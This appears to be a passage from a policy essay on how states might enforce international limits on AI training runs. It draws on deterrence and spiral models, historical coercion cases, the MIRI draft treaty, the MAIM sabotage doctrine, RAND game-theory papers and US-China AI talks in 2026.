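The simplest form of the deterrence model predicts that stronger states will get their way more often, and the figures for military strength fit that prediction poorly. Sechser has argued elsewhere that a target facing a powerful challenger has more reason to stand firm, because yielding could damage its reputation. The security scholar Barry Posen similarly suggests that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands. If that explains the pattern, the stronger challengers failed more because they did not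 assure targets that yielding would end the demands than because their threats lacked credibility.

Selection effects could produce the same figures. States often give way to a stronger neighbour before any explicit threat is made, so those that hold out until then may be unusually stubborn. Powerful states may also demand more. Sechser's comparisons look at one condition at a time, so they cannot rule out either possibility.

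His rules for choosing cases limit what an AI regime can learn from the results. He left out demands to drop a policy that the target had not yet put into effect, and threats of purely economic penalties. He would therefore have excluded a warning to Norland before its training run began and a threat to cut off its chips. His 41 per cent is more relevant to the regime's last resort, a threat to attack a site where training is already under way.

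### Germany against two opponents

When the documents are good, individual cases can show why a government gave way or refused. Imperial Germany provided an example of each model around 1900.

In the winter of 1902–03, Germany was using gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts and compensate Germans who had lost property in a civil war. German diplomats had already made enquiries in Washington and thought the United States very unlikely to object. But the United States concentrated a large naval force in the Caribbean, and Theodore Roosevelt and his diplomats issued veiled warnings. Germany agreed to arbitration. Fearon sees Germany as a challenger that wanted an easy gain and backed down when the risks rose. The case fits the deterrence model well, because Germany had underestimated American resolve and changed course when the United States showed firmness.

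Roosevelt later claimed to have given the German ambassador an ultimatum, but historians have long disagreed about whether evidence from the time supports him. Fearon himself doubts that the American moves were a very credible sign of readiness for war. If he is right, Germany may have stopped partly because it had little at stake. It wanted its money, and arbitration offered a way to get it. An AI regime might get a similar result if Norland wanted its training run only for modest commercial gains.

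Germany responded very differently to Britain in the naval race, which began at about the same time and lasted more than a decade. The British Foreign Office had its own version of the argument between the two models. In a 1907 memorandum, the official Eyre Crowe compared Germany to a blackmailer who would demand more after every concession, and recommended firmness. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as head of the office, wrote a rebuttal. He thought Germany was a touchy latecomer with some fair complaints, and that the British Empire must look to foreigners like a sprawling giant with gouty fingers and toes, which screamed whenever anyone came near.

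Crowe's view largely prevailed, but Jervis writes that we still cannot be sure it was right. He suggests that a policy based on a kinder view of Germany might have appeased it. He also thinks, however, that Germany was a menace even if it did not seek domination, because it was powerful, restless and paranoid, and that Britain could not have let it win another European war, whatever its aims. The rivalry therefore illustrates how mutual suspicion feeds an arms race, but it is not clear that reassurance would have prevented the war. By 1912 Germany was shifting its spending back towards the army, and the crisis that led to war two years later began in the Balkans.

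Historians have a similar dispute about the earlier contest between Britain and France in North America. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the Seven Years' War, and that each side's countermoves turned a minor quarrel into a major one. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America had been at stake from the start, and that the first moves were small only because each side expected an easy victory. As with the United States and Japan before Pearl Harbor, the escalation alone doesn't show whether the countermoves caused the war or the stakes were already high enough to cause it.

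### After the threat succeeds

Nearly all the counts of successful threats stop when the crisis ends, which favors the deterrence model. A target that gives in may later arm or look for allies, and the dataset would still record a success.

The bitterness a threat causes sometimes fades. In 1898, after a small French expedition occupied Fashoda, on the upper Nile, Britain prepared its fleet for war and refused to bargain until the French left. France withdrew within months. Historians differ over how much the British threat mattered, since the Dreyfus affair had also divided France, its navy was weaker, and it could expect little help from its Russian ally. But the humiliation did not make France a lasting enemy. In 1904 the two countries settled their main colonial disputes in the Entente Cordiale, when both had growing reasons to worry about Germany.

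Russia helped Austria crush a revolt in Hungary in 1849, but during the Crimean War Austria threatened to join Russia's enemies, first to make Russia leave the Danubian principalities and later to make it accept peace terms. Russia gave way both times, but it then stood aside when France and Sardinia defeated Austria in 1859 and when Prussia did so in 1866. Trager (2024), in *Long Term Consequences of Aggressive Diplomacy*, compares relations between the two empires before and after the ultimatums, when they faced nearly identical foreign policy questions. He concludes that the delayed effects of threats are a main cause of later international outcomes, so states have good reason to be moderate.

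One relationship cannot show how often this happens, and Fashoda shows that a shared danger can outweigh a grudge. Still, a regime that forced Norland to cancel one run could lose Norland's help with inspections, or give Norland a reason to build its own chip factories.

### Nuclear weapons programmes

The closest precedent for an AI cap is the effort to stop states from building nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that American sanctions had a poor record of halting programmes already under way, but that the threat of them had deterred other states from starting. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law. After that, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection were much less likely to begin a programme, and the states that still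 began one were mostly isolated governments with little to lose. This is another example of Fearon's selection effect, with penalties that an AI regime might use. Having invested in a programme may also make a government less willing to stop. According to prospect theory, the psychological account that Levy draws on, people feel losses more keenly than gains and take bigger risks to avoid them. A government still considering a bomb would give up a possible gain, whereas one that has built the plants and promised its public results would have to accept a loss. A state may also persist because it fears a dangerous neighbour, as Pakistan feared India. If AI follows the same pattern, a penalty that Norland knew about before it bought the chips would be more likely to work than a harsher one announced after training had begun. But Miller's explanation depends on the target needing something from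 the states that threaten it, so a Norland with its own chips and few foreign ties might not be deterred at either stage.

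## What do proposals for enforcing AI limits assume about the states they threaten?

American sanctions against nuclear proliferation worked best on states that knew about them before starting a weapons programme. The most detailed draft of an AI cap also announces its penalties in advance, including military attack. Other proposals leave rival states to make the threats, or try to avoid threats altogether. Whether any of these proposals would work on Norland depends on why it wants the training run, and their designers have guessed quite differently about that.

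### A treaty that spells out the use of force

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, until researchers know how to control it, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

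The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The draft bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Developers had already passed the higher limit by 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that much computation. States could go on running existing models, but any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, so Norland could keep its data centre if it let the inspectors stay.

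A member that suspected Norland of cheating would first ask for an explanation. Norland would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The council could also call an inspection, and Norland would then have 24 hours to open the site. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make Norland give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

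Similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. Scher and colleagues made theirs explicit because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and think it works better when the incentives are clear. This reasoning follows the deterrence model, which usually assumes that the target is an ambitious state. Scher and colleagues instead expect most states to join willingly once they understand the danger, and want force available mainly for leaders who wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

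Such a state may be mistaken rather than greedy or frightened. In the inequality *G* + *hS* > (*q* − *a*)*C*, its leaders overestimate *G* because they ignore the chance of losing control of the AI. A penalty or better evidence could restrain them. But if they also fear the coalition, the same mistake leads them to overestimate *S*, because they expect a superintelligence to protect them.

The draft offers more assurance than a threat alone. Article XII forbids members from using an attack to gain territory or change a government. The attacker must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the danger has passed. The penalties also apply to every state, so they are weaker evidence of hostility towards Norland.

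Other provisions could make compliance feel less safe. A member may attack on credible evidence that a state "imminently intends" to break the limits, so a state could be attacked before it begins a run. The member may also act alone, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope that the council will rule quickly enough for members to wait, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The council would start with only two members, so if either of them attacked a small state, the attacker would help review its own attack.

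Article XII also commits members not to regard properly limited attacks as provocative and not to retaliate for them. This is in effect an attempt to hold *h* steady by treaty. It might keep Norland's allies out of a fight, but it would probably do less to calm Norland. In the East China Sea experiment, a fatal collision raised support for force but barely changed people's views of Chinese intentions. Article XII also applies to states outside the agreement, which would have made no such promise.

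Leaving the agreement would not make a state safe either. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still attack it afterwards if it pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. They mention stronger barriers to withdrawal, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. A state that trusted the coalition might accept these terms, but a frightened one might hide some of its chips before joining, or never join.

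The draft's precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberweapon that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These attacks are good evidence that states will sometimes carry out such threats, which should raise *q*, but weaker evidence that the threats restrain anyone, since the attackers used force only after pressure had failed.

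The draft would be least reliable against a frightened state that could retaliate, especially one with nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can respond to any coercive threat over a sufficiently important issue by raising the risk of nuclear war.

### Rivals as enforcers

States can threaten each other's AI projects without a formal agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if any state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage its projects, whether by corrupting training runs or bombing data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading AI powers are already in it. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres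 far from cities, and give rivals some view of what happens inside them.

MAIM relies on threats, as the deterrence model recommends, but the states it describes sound more like those in the spiral model. Hendrycks and colleagues write that competition between states arises "not from a desire for dominance" but from the need to protect themselves. A rival's superintelligence would endanger them whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so they threaten sabotage out of fear. But the state they threaten may have started its project out of fear too, and MAIM works only if that state backs down anyway.

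It might do so because sabotage works by denial. An asset freeze leaves the target with the model it wanted, at a price. Sabotage can leave it with nothing, as could the attacks that Article XII permits. Let *d* be the probability that sabotage stops the project, and *K* what the attempt costs the state whether or not it succeeds. Leaving aside any further damage from an attack, and assuming that a state without a project is safe from one, the state goes ahead if

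(1 − *d*)(*G* + *hS*) > *K*.

A frightened state still values the model more, but it gets that value only if the project survives. The table applies this to State B, the frightened state in the earlier example (*G* = 20, *S* = 100), using invented figures for sabotage and cost.

| State B's situation | *G* + *hS* | *d* | Expected value | *K* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frightened (*h* = 0.5)** | 70 | 0.8 | 14 | 20 | Holds back |
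| **Certain that its rival is hostile (*h* = 1)** | 120 | 0.8 | 24 | 20 | Goes ahead |
| **Frightened, and spends 10 on protecting the site** | 70 | 0.5 | 35 | 30 | Goes ahead |
| **Frightened, but the attempt is cheap** | 70 | 0.8 | 14 | 10 | Goes ahead |

Denial is therefore less vulnerable to fear than punishment is. Raising *h* from 0.1 to 0.5 made State B cheat under threat of a fine, but it would not be enough to make State B cheat under threat of denial. Extreme fear, good defences or a cheap project can each still make denial fail.

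The last row resembles an objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The commentary argues that even a credible threat might not deter a rival, because the rival would lose about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, and so may as well continue.

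Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave it less for research. It might also choose safer methods if its rivals reserved their worst threats for the most dangerous method, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. The first effect would raise *K* in the table. The second would not stop the project but could make it less dangerous.

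### Self-defence or coercion?

Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They thought it would be unstable because neither side would know when the other had reached the critical point. As Mazarr recalls in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they warned that the two sides would watch each other almost to the point of paranoia and could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

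Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the one acting coercively, and other states could treat its project as an act of war. They say the instability comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Clear warnings, inspections and a known order of escalation should reduce it.

Both sides can be right about coercion, because a threat made in self-defence can still be coercive. Neither label is enough to predict how the target will react. If Norland's leaders were frightened, they could use the same self-defence argument to justify their own project, saying they only wanted to stop the regime from dominating them. Calling their project an act of war would then confirm their fear.

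Hendrycks and Khoja have a point about instability, since states would have reasons to sabotage each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that adopts sabotage as a doctrine gives its rivals more reason to expect it. Hendrycks and Khoja also write that states disrupt projects "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". Norland can't control what its rivals perceive. If they mistake an ordinary data centre for a threat, Norland could suffer the penalty despite complying, so *a* may be well above zero. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents admit.

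Vague limits have a similar drawback. Hendrycks and Khoja consider some ambiguity useful. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold lies. If a rival misunderstood a limit on AI, they say, mild early sabotage could make the limit clear. This might restrain an ambitious state that otherwise felt safe. A frightened state could instead conclude that only abandoning AI would protect it, and that the mild sabotage was the start of a larger attack.

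The disagreement is sharpest over what it means when a state protects its data centres. MAIM's supporters want states to avoid "hardening", or protecting their projects against sabotage, when others could see it as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardened its project anyway, refused to negotiate and ignored milder sabotage, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a state that had already suffered sabotage would have good reason to protect itself whatever its intentions. It might also refuse inspections for fear of showing saboteurs where to strike.

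Suppose the members think there is a 30 per cent chance that Norland is hostile, and that a hostile Norland would certainly harden its site. If they see it harden the site, their estimate should become *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)π), where *h* is their initial estimate and π is the chance that a peaceful Norland would do the same. If π is 10 per cent, the estimate should rise to 81 per cent. But if the threat of sabotage raises π to 90 per cent, the estimate should rise only to 32 per cent. The threat therefore makes hardening much weaker evidence of hostility.

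MAIM is most likely to fail against a state that expects its rivals to dominate it whether or not it holds back. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe one such case, in which a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### States that would rather not race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also expect that rivals might attack a superintelligence project, but they treat this as a reason never to start one. Advocates of a US race to superintelligence assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument, then argue that they make racing very dangerous. A racing state risks provoking a war and losing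 control of its AI. Even if it avoids both, it risks giving whoever controls the AI enormous power at home.

They conclude that such states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a "trust dilemma". These states need a way to verify that nobody is cheating. Penalties add little if each state would rather comply as long as the others do. This is close to the spiral model, since the states they describe seek security.

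Their argument still relies partly on threats. One of the three dangers that make racing unattractive is that rivals might attack, and a state certain that they never would might find racing more tempting. Unlike in MAIM, nobody has to announce the threat or organise policy around it.

Their hopes for verification are also open to doubt. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the economy, the conditions under which verification has worked before. Vaynman and Volpe, who placed AI in arms control's "dead zone", reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AI in general. Both views could be right if governments built superintelligence in separate, secret facilities. But Hendrycks and colleagues observe that some of the world's most powerful corporations are already financing projects aimed at superintelligence, which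 suggests it may grow out of the civilian industry.

A greedy state would be the obvious problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument. If Norland would rather be the only country with a superintelligence than join the others in holding back, it would treat proof that they were complying as a chance to build one alone. An ill-informed Norland would also be a problem, since it might not see the dangers that are supposed to restrain it. And a leader who expected to control the AI personally could count a concentration of power at home as part of *G*, even if it endangered the country.

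Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, leave more room for such cases. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people across all intellectual work.) They favour cooperation but would add "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures". They also think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. So while Norland needs to believe that the regime will leave it alone if it complies, the regime's members also need to believe that Norland would not use a powerful AI model against them.

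### Defending AI projects

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also be more open about its plans. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges to be enough, so he also proposes better intelligence about rivals, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and hardening data centres.

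This plan still uses deterrence, but against the would-be saboteur rather than the developer. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his account, the nuclear peace held because neither side could disarm the other with a surprise attack, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. He argues that a standing threat to strike first would have undermined that peace.

The pledge depends on how states expect AI to develop. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment will give one country complete dominance. He sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders expect such a moment, but accepts that this could change if a "single, profound threshold" appeared. A state that believed its rival was about to cross such a threshold might break its pledge. An ambitious state could also rely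 on the pledge for protection while building whatever it liked. Even the advice to keep up could cause alarm, because a rival may not be able to tell whether a state is investing to avoid falling behind or to get ahead.

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains why reassurance is hard. Reputations change slowly, and foreign audiences can nearly always find some word or action that fits what they already suspect. If a government's actions contradict its words, those audiences will believe the actions. He suggests that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. An AI regime might therefore supply Norland with computing power month by month, instead of offering one large payment for cancelling its run.

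Mueller later helped to design a strategy that relies less on a rival's trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. Such defences reduce *S* in the inequality, because a state that can survive its rival's lead has less need to rush its own project or to attack. A government could begin this work without first deciding whether its rival was greedy or frightened.

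Its main weakness is that defence may not keep up. Mueller notes in an earlier chapter that a state pays for most defences in advance, and an attacker can then choose whatever remains unprotected. Fearon is fairly optimistic about the worst danger, a surprise attack that destroys a country's nuclear forces. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse realistically. The defender could also add decoys or hide more weapons. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists a similar argument, that states can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks. If this is right, a nuclear-armed state could fall behind in AI without losing its independence, though a state without nuclear weapons could not count on that.

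Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough. They expect attack to outpace defence in at least some fields, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Their main fear is an AI that escapes human control, and a country prepared for a hostile government might not be prepared for that. The Rideout strategy could work well against a frightened state, because it demands nothing and threatens only those who attack. It would do much less about an ambitious or careless state, because nobody would try to stop that state's project.

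States could also adopt different proposals and misread one another as a result. If Norland followed the Rideout strategy, it would strengthen and disperse its data centres to survive an attack. Members that had adopted MAIM could take this as preparation for a bid for dominance and sabotage the sites before Norland had finished. Mueller's list of ways to reassure a rival includes the opposite policy of deliberately leaving AI infrastructure open to attack. That might convince the members that Norland did not plan to dominate them, but it would also make an attack easier if they were not convinced.

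## Which model fits the United States, China and other AI developers?

Each enforcement proposal rests on a guess about why states want powerful AI, and that guess may be right for only some developers. The United States and China both have ambitions and fears, so neither the deterrence model nor the spiral model fits them well, and which one fits better depends largely on what their leaders think AI can do. A smaller state that imports its chips would probably be easier to deter if the United States and China acted together. A company facing its own government comes closest to the deterrence model.

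### American and Chinese motives

The two governments' joint language in 2026 was friendly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May reported that the two presidents wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, used nearly the same phrase and called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious, discussing the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation.

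The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

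On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks with China would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later the next round was still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

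None of these announcements limits AI or threatens a penalty, so they are little evidence of how either country would respond to an enforcement threat. A greedy state could agree to talks as readily as a frightened one, because it would give up almost nothing by talking. The incident channel could still help prevent a spiral. If an American model broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington could explain this before Beijing treated the break-in as an attack, and would also learn how Beijing had interpreted it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, conflict lasts longest when the side that acted peacefully never finds out that the other side misread its action.

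Both countries show some signs of ambition. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership in AI. A Chinese official could easily read that as a wish to dominate, and an American official could defend it as insurance against Chinese dominance. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted Xi's aims at the May summit as prolonging the trade war truce, gaining time and "strategic space", and getting Washington to restrain Taiwan. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon uses a Chinese attack on Taiwan as his example of what a "revisionist state", one that wants to change the existing order, might attempt with AI-guided missiles.

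Someone who sees China as revisionist can interpret its wish for time as a plan to press harder once it is stronger. But a country afraid of losing access to chips would want time too, and CSIS also thought Beijing hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls.

In July, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argued that the Trump administration had sought AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further. If Chinese leaders share that expectation, *a* in the inequality *G* + *hS* > (*q* − *a*)*C* is high, because they think they will be punished whether or not they comply. But state media also write to persuade, so their commentary is weak evidence of what leaders believe in private.

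Taiwan shows how hard it is to place either country in Glaser's categories. The Chinese government regards the island as Chinese territory and can describe taking control of it as recovering lost land, whereas the US government would see it as expansion. China could therefore look greedy to Americans while its leaders felt they were defending their country. Van Evera thought refusing a claim was most dangerous when the claimant sincerely believed in it, as Chinese leaders appear to.

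The evidence suggests that the United States and China are each partly greedy and partly insecure, which makes them the hardest kind of state to influence with threats. Each wants to lead in AI and has reason to fear what the other would do with a lead.

### Expecting a decisive advantage

Leaders' beliefs about AI affect how ambitious and how frightened they are. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked when a state might attack because it expected AGI to change the balance of power. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in their framework:

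- the kind of shift in power that the state expects
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
- how much it would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the chance that a stronger rival would make extreme demands

The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect change to be rapid and whoever builds AGI first to keep the lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that has fallen behind can still hope to catch up, so it has less reason to attack.

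The same beliefs make a limit on AI harder to enforce. A government that expects AGI to decide who dominates the world will put a high value on both *G*, what it would gain from the capability, and *S*, the protection the capability would give against a hostile rival. A penalty that would restrain a government with modest expectations might not restrain this one.

Burdette and Demelash judged that war over AGI was unlikely, but found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of their paper, repeats both conclusions in its abstract. The second is awkward for an AI regime because if the United States developed AGI first and then bombed a Chinese data centre in the name of a training cap, Beijing would have great difficulty telling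 enforcement from an attempt to keep a monopoly.

Clark points out a dilemma for people who advise governments: explaining how powerful AI could become may make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant is hardly acceptable. This matters particularly to supporters of a cap, who need leaders to take AI seriously. Which danger they emphasise probably matters, because a leader who believes AGI would let a rival win has a reason to race or attack, while one who believes it could escape everyone's control has a reason to want the whole race to stop.

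### Nuclear weapons and falling behind

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state could fall behind in AI and still be very hard to conquer. He uses the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of the United States' population, yet is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads but still hasn't been able to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons.

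Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more.

To escape this, a state would need either a surprise attack that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence against nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks the defence would be even harder to achieve than the attack, because the rival could fire missiles that change course at random or smuggle small nuclear devices into the country beforehand. He notes that worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

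IAPS divides the case for MAIM into three claims: China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would sabotage American projects to prevent this, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If Fearon is right, Chinese leaders would have good reason to reject the first claim, because their nuclear weapons would still protect China's survival.

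A state that already has this protection needs AI less, so its *S* is lower and fear gives it less reason to cheat. In the earlier example, the frightened State B had an *S* of 100 and cheated because its left-hand side was 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70, against an expected penalty of 60. With an *S* of 30, the left-hand side would be only 35 and State B would comply. But nuclear weapons also make it more dangerous to attack their owner. If the threatened punishment is a military strike, this lowers *q*, the chance of punishment for cheating. A nuclear-armed China might therefore be less easily frightened by an enforcement threat and less inclined to believe it. Nuclear weapons would do less to lower *q* if the threatened punishment were sanctions.

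Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state cares about. Fearon allows that the first country to use AI well in war might seize "marginal territory", and that China could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He expects AI to favour defenders on the whole, since attackers must cross open ground, but time lags could matter. If AI began to endanger a state's nuclear forces, the state would probably restore them by building more or different weapons, and that arms race would bring its own dangers. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might themselves become a threat, which is the main fear behind some proposals for a cap.

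Leaders might not believe Fearon anyway. According to the editors' summary of the collection, Mueller warns that fear of a disarming attack could lead a state to strike first even if such an attack were technically impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long "pre-AGI zone", in which no government knows how far its rivals have got. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries that race neglect safety and security. A training cap would address Brundage's worry but could prolong the period that concerns Kreps, unless each government learned from inspections what the others were doing.

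### Two games about the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses game theory to examine when two countries would choose to hold back. Each country chooses between developing AGI cautiously and racing, and the model assumes that one of them will develop it first. Racing improves a country's chance of being first, but if either races, both face a greater danger, such as misuse, war or loss of control.

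Four quantities decide the outcome (some letters differ from those in the RAND report, to avoid a clash with earlier ones):

- *W* is what the winner gets.
- *L* is what the other country gets.
- *x* is the chance, below one half, that a cautious country still wins against one that races.
- *R* is the cost of the added danger to each country.

If both are cautious, each has an even chance of winning. A country that switches to racing raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so mutual caution is stable only if

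(0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*) < *R*.

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by racing against a cautious rival, and the right-hand side is what it loses through the added danger. With the invented figures *W* = 100, *L* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives a country's expected result when the loss from the added danger is 10 and when it is 25.

| Cost of the danger | Both are cautious | It races, rival is cautious | It is cautious, rival races | Both race |
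|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***R* = 10** | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| ***R* = 25** | 60 | 51 | 19 | 35 |

When *R* is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 60 they get if both are cautious to the 50 they get if both race. When *R* is 25, a country does best by copying its rival, so both may be cautious or both may race. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game and conclude that cooperation would still require ways to verify what the other side is doing.

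Their model has no outside penalty, but adding one is easy. When *R* is 10, a country that races against a cautious rival gains 6, so an expected penalty greater than 6 would make mutual caution stable. The penalty is necessary here even if neither country is greedy in Glaser's sense and each fully trusts the other to be cautious.

When *R* is 25, trust alone could keep both countries cautious. Each does better to be cautious if it thinks the other is less than 36 per cent likely to race. An expected penalty of 5 would raise that limit to 56 per cent. But if the threat of the penalty made each country think its rival was 60 per cent likely to race, the threat would cause both to race, as in the spiral model.

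Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in repeated rounds until one develops AGI. Cooperation is then easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. In the example with *R* = 10, if the chance of AGI is 10 per cent in each round, mutual caution is stable when each country gains at least 0.7 more per round from it than from racing alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, each must gain at least 6 more. That could be difficult to arrange, because a company that races may well earn more before AGI arrives.

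In a repeated game, each country can also threaten to race if the other does. This milder threat involves no sabotage or sanctions, and a country that wants mutual restraint has good reason to avoid triggering it. But it works only if each country can detect when the other is racing, and carrying it out increases the danger for everyone.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reached a bleaker result. In the simplest version of its game, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of striking first makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation or AI that does not do what its makers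 intended.

The two papers reach different conclusions about whether repetition helps, but in both, a shared danger can make restraint worthwhile. Neither establishes how large that danger is or how large Chinese and American leaders think it is. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the countries have the same information, beliefs and payoffs, and acknowledge that real countries may not. For example, the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, and China about putting them to wide use. If so, China might give up less than the United States by accepting a cap on new training runs, provided it could still use existing models.

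### Playing out the race

Role-playing exercises let people respond to events that equations leave out. In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, teams typically play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says the game's developers reported that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". These governments resemble the frightened state in the spiral model, but Burdette and Demelash conclude that a leader protecting its monopoly is more likely to attack than a state that is behind.

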